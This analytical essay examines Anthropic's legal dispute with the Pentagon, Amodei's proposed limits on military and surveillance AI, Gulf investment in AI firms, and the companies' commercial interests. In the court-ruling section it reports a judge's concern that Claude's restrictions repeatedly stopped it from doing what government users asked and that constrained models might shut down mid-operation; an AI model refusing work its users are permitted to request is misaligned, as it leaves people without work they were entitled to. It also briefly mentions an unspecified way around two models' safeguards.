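The Pentagon accepted that ban, which makes it harder to believe that officials found a limit on surveillance intolerable in itself. Perhaps they objected less because OpenAI had accepted the principle of lawful use, or because they trusted the company. They may also have thought that Anthropic would interpret its terms more aggressively.

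### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Congress passed one of the laws after becoming concerned in 2010 that foreign suppliers might sabotage military computer systems. Lin heard the challenge to the designation under that law, along with challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Challenges under the other law, from 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

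Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and the government no longer disputed that the company could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. They had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, continued to negotiate after the designation, and later worked with the company on its Mythos model. She concluded that they had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

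The appeals court reached nearly the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, noting that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not to punish the company for its opinions. He was also concerned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

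The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their views of the government's motives. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but training can still make a model refuse a task, so a commander could reasonably worry about refusals in battle. There is less reason in the record to worry about refusals from Claude Gov, because Lin found that the refusals the government cited in her case came from the ordinary commercial version, which a health agency had been using.

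Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she thought the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

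That petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Until then, the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of military systems, but Lin's ruling lets contractors do other business with Anthropic.

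In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Its chief technology officer said about 90% had already moved. The administration was divided. The Pentagon held to the ban on Anthropic after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks about the company (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

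Neither court case could have restored the limits that started the dispute. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, so it could have switched from Anthropic to a company with fewer conditions. Her ruling protects suppliers from being punished for objecting publicly, but it does not protect Americans from surveillance by an agency that uses another company's model.

### Did a company override an elected government?

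Anthropic's defenders believe the company upheld limits that the state lacked. Amodei had warned in January that existing law was unprepared for AI surveillance, and a month later he refused to supply the tool for it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars. According to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs supporting the company.

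Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, sees the same refusal as a threat to democratic government. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he argues that laws passed by an elected Congress should determine how the government uses AI. The public elects the president, who is responsible for the armed forces, but it did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. Even if Amodei has good intentions, power becomes more concentrated in private hands if his view prevails over the president's.

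Thompson quotes a related point from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, that someone has to interpret the exceptions, however simple they sound. Suppose a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defense, and the navy parks an aircraft carrier off the coast of a country that considers this an act of aggression. If the supplier decides whether the carrier's weapons are defensive, it's helping to run American foreign policy.

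Thompson's own main argument starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that might rival the American military, and no government would tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic must leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He is predicting what states do when a private body threatens their control, and he does not want Anthropic destroyed.

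This prediction has held up fairly well. The government did try to cripple Anthropic, and in June it also showed how completely it could control the company by ordering it to suspend two models. Indian developers lost access to them overnight. Constantin describes a presidential memo from that month that requires suppliers to get the government's permission before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. But these events suggest that Anthropic was much further from rivaling the state than Thompson feared.

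His democratic argument is strongest where a company has no real competitors. In early 2026 Anthropic was close to that position on classified systems, so its terms affected what the military could do. Michael made the most troubling claim, that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. That would give a private company a say in military operations as they happened. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if exceptions to that policy required a call to the company, a general would have good reason to want a different arrangement.

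The argument is weaker against a company that only declines to sell something, because refusing a sale does not put the company in charge of the Pentagon. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and it had one within hours. The requirement that suppliers accept "any lawful use" came from Hegseth's memo, not from a law passed by Congress. Where Congress has made no rule about a new technology, that requirement leaves the choice to the executive.

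Thompson shares Amodei's discomfort about surveillance. He thinks many old protections came from the effort it took to watch people, and AI removes that effort. He wants new laws and stronger oversight, but he disagrees with Amodei, mostly about what should happen before those laws exist.

### Amodei's and Altman's answers

Amodei agreed in his February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and was refusing only two uses. He claimed only a supplier's right to withhold its product in narrow cases. For the longer term, he wants outside checks on both the government and AI companies. His June essay cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one way to make AI companies more accountable, though voters do not choose the trust's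 members.

Altman sided more clearly with elected officials. In public posts after OpenAI's deal, he said that unelected companies should not have more power than a democratic government and that he was surprised people were debating it. He feared companies acting as if they had more power, but also a government that decided mass surveillance of its citizens was acceptable. He said he would rather go to jail than follow an unconstitutional order. He also thought the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

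In practice the two men are closer than this suggests. The law allows the use of purchased data to watch Americans, but OpenAI forbids it, so Altman also claimed a right to refuse some lawful uses. Both men left military decisions to the government. But Altman relied more on the government to respect its own rules, and his company got the contract.

Their different choices also show a weakness in using companies as a check. Refusal worked for the Soviet soldiers because many refused and the plotters could not replace them in time. The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, and it expected to finish replacing Claude within about seven months. If every frontier company had insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without frontier models. But an agreement among a few companies to refuse the government something would be a much greater exercise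 of private power than anything Anthropic did alone.

### The limits Amodei proposed in June

Laws would avoid this problem because they bind every supplier and voters can replace the people who write them. In June 2026, Amodei proposed four: an off switch for autonomous weapons, a ban on using such weapons domestically, an end to bulk purchases of Americans' data, and equal AI advice for anyone facing government action. Developers might train the weapons to look for and obey legitimate authority, either instead of the off switch or in addition to it. Ideally, the ban on domestic use would also cover the police. The right to AI advice could extend the constitutional right to a lawyer, or the law on how agencies make decisions.

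The rules for weapons most directly address the problem that so few people would be needed to operate a drone army. If a judge held an off switch, a president could not use the drones against the public unless the judge let it happen. But the switch would have to work without the executive's help, and the judge would have to learn of the abuse in time to stop it.

Training weapons to recognize legitimate authority would work faster, but it is open to the Pentagon's complaint about Claude, because a drone that refuses illegal orders might also mistakenly refuse legal ones. The appeals court let the government blacklist a supplier partly out of fear of such failures. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Congress would probably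 have to explicitly require such training and set standards for testing it before any supplier dared to offer it.

The proposal on data would not address all of the danger Amodei described in January, because the government could still record conversations in public places itself. A right to AI advice would help a defendant in court but not someone who never learns that an agency is watching them. Amodei also called mass propaganda a bright red line in January, but none of the four proposals covers it.

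Congress had taken only partial steps on these issues when Amodei wrote. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. In its defense bill for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to Amodei's concern about fingers on the button, but it covers only nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and for killing without human authorization.

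Other members of a democratic coalition have gaps in their laws too. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A European company that wanted to refuse a military use would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did.

### Can the premise hold before the limits exist?

The dispute is some evidence for Amodei's premise. A single judge suspended an order from the president and a ban from his defense secretary, and the government complied for more than five months while it fought the case. In an autocracy, Anthropic would probably have had no independent court to turn to.

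But these checks worked slowly, and the plaintiff was unusually strong. Anthropic had money, lawyers, a famous product and a written record of what officials had said. A citizen whose messages an AI system had secretly searched would have none of these, and might never know they had grounds to sue. The higher court has so far left the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks when the government's security powers conflict with outside limits.

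Timing makes this worse, because Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive within a year or two and complains that Congress can take several years to act. If he is right about both, the government will have powerful AI before Congress limits its use, unless Congress moves much faster than usual. Passing limits early would also be easier, because a government that had already replaced most of its soldiers and analysts with AI would depend less on people who might insist on obeying a new law.

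A small lead requires less trust in a government than predominance does. While rivals are only months behind and armies still consist mostly of people, a government that abused its AI would face resistance at home and abroad. Predominance in powerful AI would remove much of that resistance. The premise that democratic governments can be trusted with the lead is therefore reasonable for a democracy trying not to fall behind today, but unproven for the predominance Amodei wants democracies to reach.

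One way to close the gap would be to make access to the most capable AI conditional on the safeguards. Congress could use the annual defense bill to bar the Pentagon from buying autonomous weapons until the courts had a working off switch. Amodei already proposes, similarly, that countries wanting to join his coalition adopt safeguards like his four before they can share its chips. By his own account of American law in June, the United States did not yet meet that standard.

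## Whether undemocratic partners fit the argument

The United States may not yet meet Amodei's standard, but Americans can vote their government out, which people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) cannot do. Hereditary rulers govern the country's seven emirates, and political parties are illegal. Yet the UAE is building a huge AI data center with OpenAI, and its state-backed funds own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the UAE belongs to the democratic side in AI, "democratic" must mean something other than letting people choose their rulers.

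### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would be the largest such project outside the United States. A week later OpenAI announced the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*, the Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle run it, Cisco handles security, and Nvidia supplies the chips. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would hold very roughly 500,000 to 670,000 chips, and the whole campus 2.5 to 3.3 million. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that powerful AI would need millions of chips.

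Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to G42, on condition that it meet security and reporting requirements. These terms should help keep the technology away from China, but none of them limits how the Emirati government may use AI on people in the UAE.

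OpenAI nevertheless presented the project as a way to spread democratic AI. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, it described its program for foreign governments as "rooted in democratic values" and looked forward to a "democratically powered AI network". It said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and that the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Broad access may well help ordinary Emiratis, but it gives them no say over their government. OpenAI announced no conditions about courts, elections or surveillance, so "democratic" here describes the country the technology comes from.

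Construction began in 2025, and the partners expected the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, to come online in 2026. In mid-November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described that capacity as "supposed to be live this year". War had complicated the plan. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, Reuters' sources said officials would probably spread the later phases around the country, put some buildings underground and add air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

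OpenAI has since expanded its work with the Emirati government. On November 2, Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that they cover everything from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026), Altman also said that people must keep control of AI, a principle with "no room for debate". But in Abu Dhabi, members of the ruling family will have the most control over the government's AI.

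### Amodei's message on Gulf money

Anthropic used to refuse money from the Gulf. It turned down Saudi investors in 2024, and Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company avoided the region for national security and moral reasons. Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states could not overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people.

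In July 2025 he told his staff, in an internal message obtained by WIRED, that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar after all. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. The Decoder quotes him as writing that the decision would "enrich dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. The American Bazaar quotes his regret that the company was in this position.

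Amodei wanted purely financial investments. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because he thought the danger lay in giving authoritarian governments control over part of AI's supply chain. He also recognized that investors who might fund the next round could gain some soft power over the company. He proposed taking what money Anthropic could get without further concessions, and refusing if the investors asked for any.

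The money began to arrive within weeks. In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a significant investor in a $13 billion round. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped lead a $30 billion round, and Anthropic again listed the Qatari fund as an investor. Anthropic (2026) and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that both funds took part in a $65 billion round in May. G42 and Mubadala set up MGX, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it. According to Inc. Arabia, MGX also owns part of xAI and of OpenAI, whose shares it bought in a $6.6 billion sale by employees. Gulf funds may soon own more of OpenAI, since *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions reports that they were discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

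Amodei was right that these investments would enrich the region's rulers. Based on Anthropic's announced valuations, and ignoring shares issued to employees, each $100 million Qatar invested in September 2025 was worth about $450 million by the end of May. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported a further success for the Emirati fund.

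It is less clear that Anthropic needed the money. In February, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put MGX's planned contribution at hundreds of millions of dollars, or no more than about 3% of the round. By October, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Other investors could probably have replaced the Gulf's share of the 2026 rounds, although Amodei could not have known in July 2025 that raising money would become so easy, and Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

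### What a partner gets from money, models or chips

Six months after his message, Amodei listed the seizure of data centers by undemocratic governments among the dangers in his January essay. He noted that companies from democracies had often helped build these data centers, a description that fits Stargate UAE.

Taking Gulf money is compatible with that warning if an investor gains little power over AI, as Anthropic's share structure suggests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Even if every other shareholder voted together, they could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. The soft power that worried Amodei has probably shrunk too, since a company with $131 billion in the bank can risk offending a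 fund.

Returns from Anthropic add little to the UAE government's power. Profits help a government pay for police, weapons and favors, but Abu Dhabi's state funds already manage well over a trillion dollars. The UAE could always afford advanced chips but lacked American permission to buy them, which dividends do not provide.

Access to models gives a government more power over its own people. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence operatives had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists. Analysts have to read what the hackers steal in such an operation, and a good language model could do most of that reading. OpenAI's general rules restrict some kinds of surveillance, and its contract with the Pentagon forbids intentional surveillance of Americans. Its announcement of Stargate UAE includes no similar promise to people living in the UAE.

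But a supplier can take this power back. If OpenAI runs the model, it can look for abuse and cut off an agency that breaks the rules. That is much harder when the customer runs the model on its own closed systems, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. The Emirati plans may involve such systems, because officials are considering putting facilities for the military's data inside mountains.

**Physical control of chips** is the hardest to reverse. If Emirati soldiers took over the finished cluster, the American operators might manage to erase OpenAI's models or withhold the keys needed to run them, but the soldiers would still have half a million chips. Their government could load an open-weight Chinese model only months behind the best closed ones and run it for any purpose, without a supplier monitoring its use. This would give the government power over its own citizens and over neighbors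 that lack comparable computing capacity, though not over the United States.

Amodei may be underestimating what an undemocratic partner could do later. He argued in January that large data centers would let these countries run frontier AI but not advance it. Yet when he argues for export controls, he treats chips as the scarce input to powerful AI. A country with 3 million chips would still need researchers, but it could hire them more easily than China can make chips.

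Anthropic has so far given Gulf states a share of its profits. Its main computing deals in May were with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and SpaceX. OpenAI has gone much further by offering the UAE profits, models and a site full of chips. That fits its 2025 aim of spreading American AI as widely as possible. It is harder to reconcile with Altman's more recent fear of concentrated power, because the UAE's citizens cannot remove their government.

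### The case for working with the Gulf

Defenders of these deals argue that the Gulf states will get advanced AI anyway, and that China will supply it if the United States refuses. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China is good evidence that the United States can get real concessions in exchange for chips. Its investment in American data centers is also good evidence, because it gives the UAE assets it could lose.

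But the argument is weaker for chips than for models. China was so short of chips itself that Huawei could not have equipped a 5-gigawatt campus in 2025, so Washington could probably have asked the UAE for more, including limits on surveillance. China's open models, however, are free to download, so a promise to cut ties with China does not stop anyone from using them. In September 2025, four months after the campus deal, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

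Defenders can also argue that contracts and American operators will keep the UAE from controlling what happens in the data centers. A contract with a government is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it, and for now that penalty is severe. If the UAE seized the first 200 megawatts, it would risk losing the other 96% of the campus, its investments in the United States and the protection of American forces while Iran is threatening it. The penalty would be smaller once the campus was complete, though the UAE would still want replacements as the chips aged.

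The bigger danger may be a change of government or alliance. In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor under Atoms for Peace, the program Amodei compared his entente strategy to. In 1979 a revolution replaced the shah, an American ally, with a hostile government, and the reactor stayed in Tehran. A contract with today's Emirati rulers would offer little protection against a similar change.

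### Who belongs to the coalition?

Critics can object that these deals create a bloc that is aligned with Washington but democratic only in name. The published terms support this objection, since they required the UAE to satisfy the United States about China, security and investment, but not to give its citizens any new protection. The United States requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to the UAE, but it also requires them for sales to democratic Brazil, in both cases to stop the chips from helping China. American policy thus depends mainly on whether a country can be trusted with the technology, and little on whether it holds elections.

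An alliance with undemocratic members can still serve democracy. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and it strengthened the alliance against the Soviet Union. A coalition that needs energy, money and sites for data centers might reasonably accept the UAE for similar reasons. Its members would have to defend the arrangement as a military and commercial bargain, without claiming that every partner shares their values.

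The Portuguese precedent is less reassuring if Amodei is right about AI. Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 because army officers turned against it. If powerful AI lets rulers do without people like them, as Amodei fears, a friendly dictatorship could become as permanent as one in China. A coalition that supplied a friendly dictatorship with models and chips might end a foreign threat to democracy while making it impossible for that country's own people ever to gain democracy.

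His June 2026 proposal addresses this problem more fully than the campus deal does, because every member would need safeguards against AI-powered repression at home. A monarchy could join without holding elections, so the proposal doesn't strictly require democracy either. But the UAE would have to accept checks that its rulers could not remove, such as inspectors with access to records of how its police and intelligence agencies used the models. OpenAI and Oracle, which operate Stargate UAE, could help provide those records. The United States could demand them before licensing the chips for the rest of the campus, while it still had most of the chips left to offer.

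## What the leading companies gain

Amodei and Altman say that democracies, or the United States, should lead in AI, but companies own the models that make up the American lead. Chhabra acknowledged this in his Senate testimony for Anthropic when he called each part of the contest with China critical to ensuring that American frontier developers "remain dominant". If the policies the two men want succeed, their companies will be among those that gain the most.

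### Who would hold the lead?

At Anthropic, eleven people, none of them elected by the public, would have most of the formal control. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary vote, which lets them choose three of the company's seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four. The trust had four members and a vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, and existing trustees appoint new ones. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

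OpenAI is governed differently, but voters have no more say in it. Since a reorganization in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has appointed the board of the company that makes ChatGPT, and nobody outside the foundation elects its directors.

Many more people share in the profits. Anthropic (2026) reported that its shares began trading on November 19, and that the share sale and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $119.5 billion before costs. The private buyers included Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Zinner puts Google's stake at 13.4% and Amazon's at 14.6%, and neither stake carries a general vote.

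These holdings make the leading companies less independent of one another than they look. Google trains its own frontier models and also profits when Anthropic's sell well. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and now some of Anthropic. Five of the seven private buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner found no sign that suppliers have used their contracts to put pressure on Anthropic, but the shared ownership still matters to anyone who counts on competition to stop one company from dominating.

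Other democracies have even less control over the lead. In June, the American government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. By August, Britain was studying how losing access to American models would harm its economy and security, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Britain would surely belong to any coalition of democracies, but it could not count on access to the coalition's best AI.

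### What each request is worth

**Chip controls** help both companies by keeping their Chinese rivals short of computing power. American companies can also buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China. In his testimony, Chhabra asked the government to keep even the H200, an older Nvidia chip, out of China. Anthropic has a large stake in the supply of chips. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in its October filing. By the final prospectus, its commitments of all kinds were roughly $900 billion.

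The controls may also hurt the companies. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the risks Anthropic described to investors, lists further changes in export policy as a threat to the price and terms of computing power. China might also retaliate by restricting American models. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect, but Anthropic presumably expects to gain, since it keeps asking for stricter controls.

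Export controls have already hurt Anthropic once. The June order against Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, relied on the same kind of legal power that Amodei wants the government to use against China. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers until the government lifted the order. The government was worried about a way around the models' safeguards, a problem Anthropic called minor. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the capability as normal in any model that can write secure code. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

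**Action against distillation** is closer to a pure gain for the leading companies. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research without paying for it, and can then undercut Anthropic's prices. Stopping this may also benefit the public, because the copy might lack Claude's safeguards. But customers who would have bought the cheaper copy lose, and many of them live in poorer countries.

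Anthropic did give up money for a related policy in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" (Semafor, *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms*, 2025). Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the loss was a few percent. Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year, nearly ten times as much. If sales to Chinese-owned companies had grown as quickly, Anthropic would now be giving up a few billion dollars a year.

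The refusal partly served Anthropic's commercial interests. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives national security as the main reason, but also mentions that such customers could distill Anthropic's models and compete with American companies globally. But Anthropic lost the sales immediately, while any benefit from weaker Chinese competitors would come later and be shared with OpenAI and Google. Chhabra said that no other frontier company had adopted the same rule. Of the measures discussed here, this one is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to follow its own recommendations.

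Public support for infrastructure helps the companies most directly. Altman asked for it in 2024, and Amodei has backed the Trump administration's efforts to expand the energy supply. If public guarantees reduced the interest on $100 billion of borrowing for data centers by one percentage point, the borrowers would save $1 billion a year and taxpayers would carry the risk of default. Cheaper power and faster permits would help smaller AI companies too, but the biggest users would save the most.

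Mandatory testing imposes costs that some companies can bear more easily than others. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Start-ups escape this burden because the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei (2025) pointed out the exemption in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, and added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it.

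If a stricter law required tests that cost $20 million a year, a company just above the limit, with $600 million in revenue, would spend over 3% of its revenue on them. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026, would spend 0.03%. A company that already does the tests would pay almost nothing extra. But a law that let regulators block a dangerous model could cost the leading companies far more than testing, because they are the most likely to build one.

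**Government contracts** matter more for influence than for income. The Pentagon agreement of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue over the same length of time at its October 2025 rate. Anthropic also offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1, presumably hoping agencies would come to depend on it and pay more later. The dispute with the Pentagon showed how much such a customer can harm a supplier that annoys it. Chhabra had asked that the armed forces use models from all the American frontier companies, which would also help Anthropic's competitors.

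Self-interest therefore explains some of these requests better than others. A company that cared only about profit would want infrastructure subsidies, protection from distillation, and perhaps chip controls. It would have less reason to support a safety law that its main competitors did not endorse, or to turn away paying customers. OpenAI's requests of 2025, which included relief from state laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted work, were mostly for things that would reduce its costs.

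### Huang's and Sacks's accusations

At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said Amodei believed that AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang gave no example of Amodei saying this. Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed it and had asked for transparency rules that would cover Anthropic too (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumor that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the only private company in the world, which Anthropic called nonsense.

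Huang has interests of his own, because chip controls stop Nvidia from selling its best products to China. Nvidia has since bought shares in Amodei's company, Anthropic, so it now makes money if Anthropic succeeds.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made a more specific charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for the industry's benefit. Sacks claimed that Anthropic frightens people about AI so that governments will adopt rules only a rich company can follow, and that start-ups then fail. He called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state laws.

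The exemption in SB 53 is a strong reply to Sacks, because a company trying to crush start-ups would not ask for a law that leaves them out. Also, if the law protected big companies from small ones, OpenAI and Google should have wanted it too, but Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but he is not neutral, since his firm has invested in it.

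When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing power. Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". If Amodei is right about computing power, the companies with the most chips will dominate with or without regulation, so leaving AI alone will not keep it decentralized.

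### Karpf on the share sale

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, makes a criticism that these replies don't answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence was the share sale that Anthropic was planning in September. Amodei was warning about a race driven by commercial incentives, yet he was, in Karpf's words, "not worried enough to delay going public". The sale went ahead two months later.

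Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, often by making its competitors do what it already does. This explains better than Sacks's theory why Anthropic supported SB 53 when the other big companies didn't. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. If he is right, appealing to its leaders' consciences can't solve the problem, because good people who run a company in a race will keep finding reasons why winning is the responsible choice.

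The share sale is weaker evidence than it first appears. Delaying it would not have slowed OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic had to publish far more about its finances and risks to sell shares. Investors also cannot force the founders to put profit first, because the founders control the ordinary vote. But Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the two sales and intends to spend some of it on more computing power, which makes the race faster.

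The filing supports Karpf more strongly. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Amodei fears that this same recursive self-improvement could give one leader a runaway advantage. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that it downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's founders may still sincerely fear what they are building.

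Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay might be sincere but was also well timed as marketing, since Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. AI companies release updates so often that this coincidence means little.

### Lovely on consent

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the public should have decided whether anyone could build powerful AI. On November 25, Amodei wrote that the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI was a constant theme of his essays. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that any such process would begin with the question of whether to build it. He believes that no public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labor, and that Amodei has made the choice for everyone else. People may help adjust the product, as about 1,000 Americans did when Anthropic invited the public to help revise the principles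 it trains Claude to follow, but the company decides what to do with their answers.

In a September CBS interview that Lovely also quotes, a reporter asked Amodei whether he would hand his technology to the government. Amodei said he would not want a single government to have it, because one government could abuse it as easily as one company. He would accept "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, but he was unsure about handing anything over and thought it would take years to arrange. Since Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive in 2027, Lovely concludes that Amodei sees democratic control as something nice to have later.

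Defenders of the companies can answer that democracies have almost never voted on an invention in advance, and held no referendum on the car or the internet. Legislatures can regulate or ban AI, and so far they have mostly let the companies continue. Lovely's prediction about how people would vote is also a guess, since many might accept the risk in return for cures and higher incomes.

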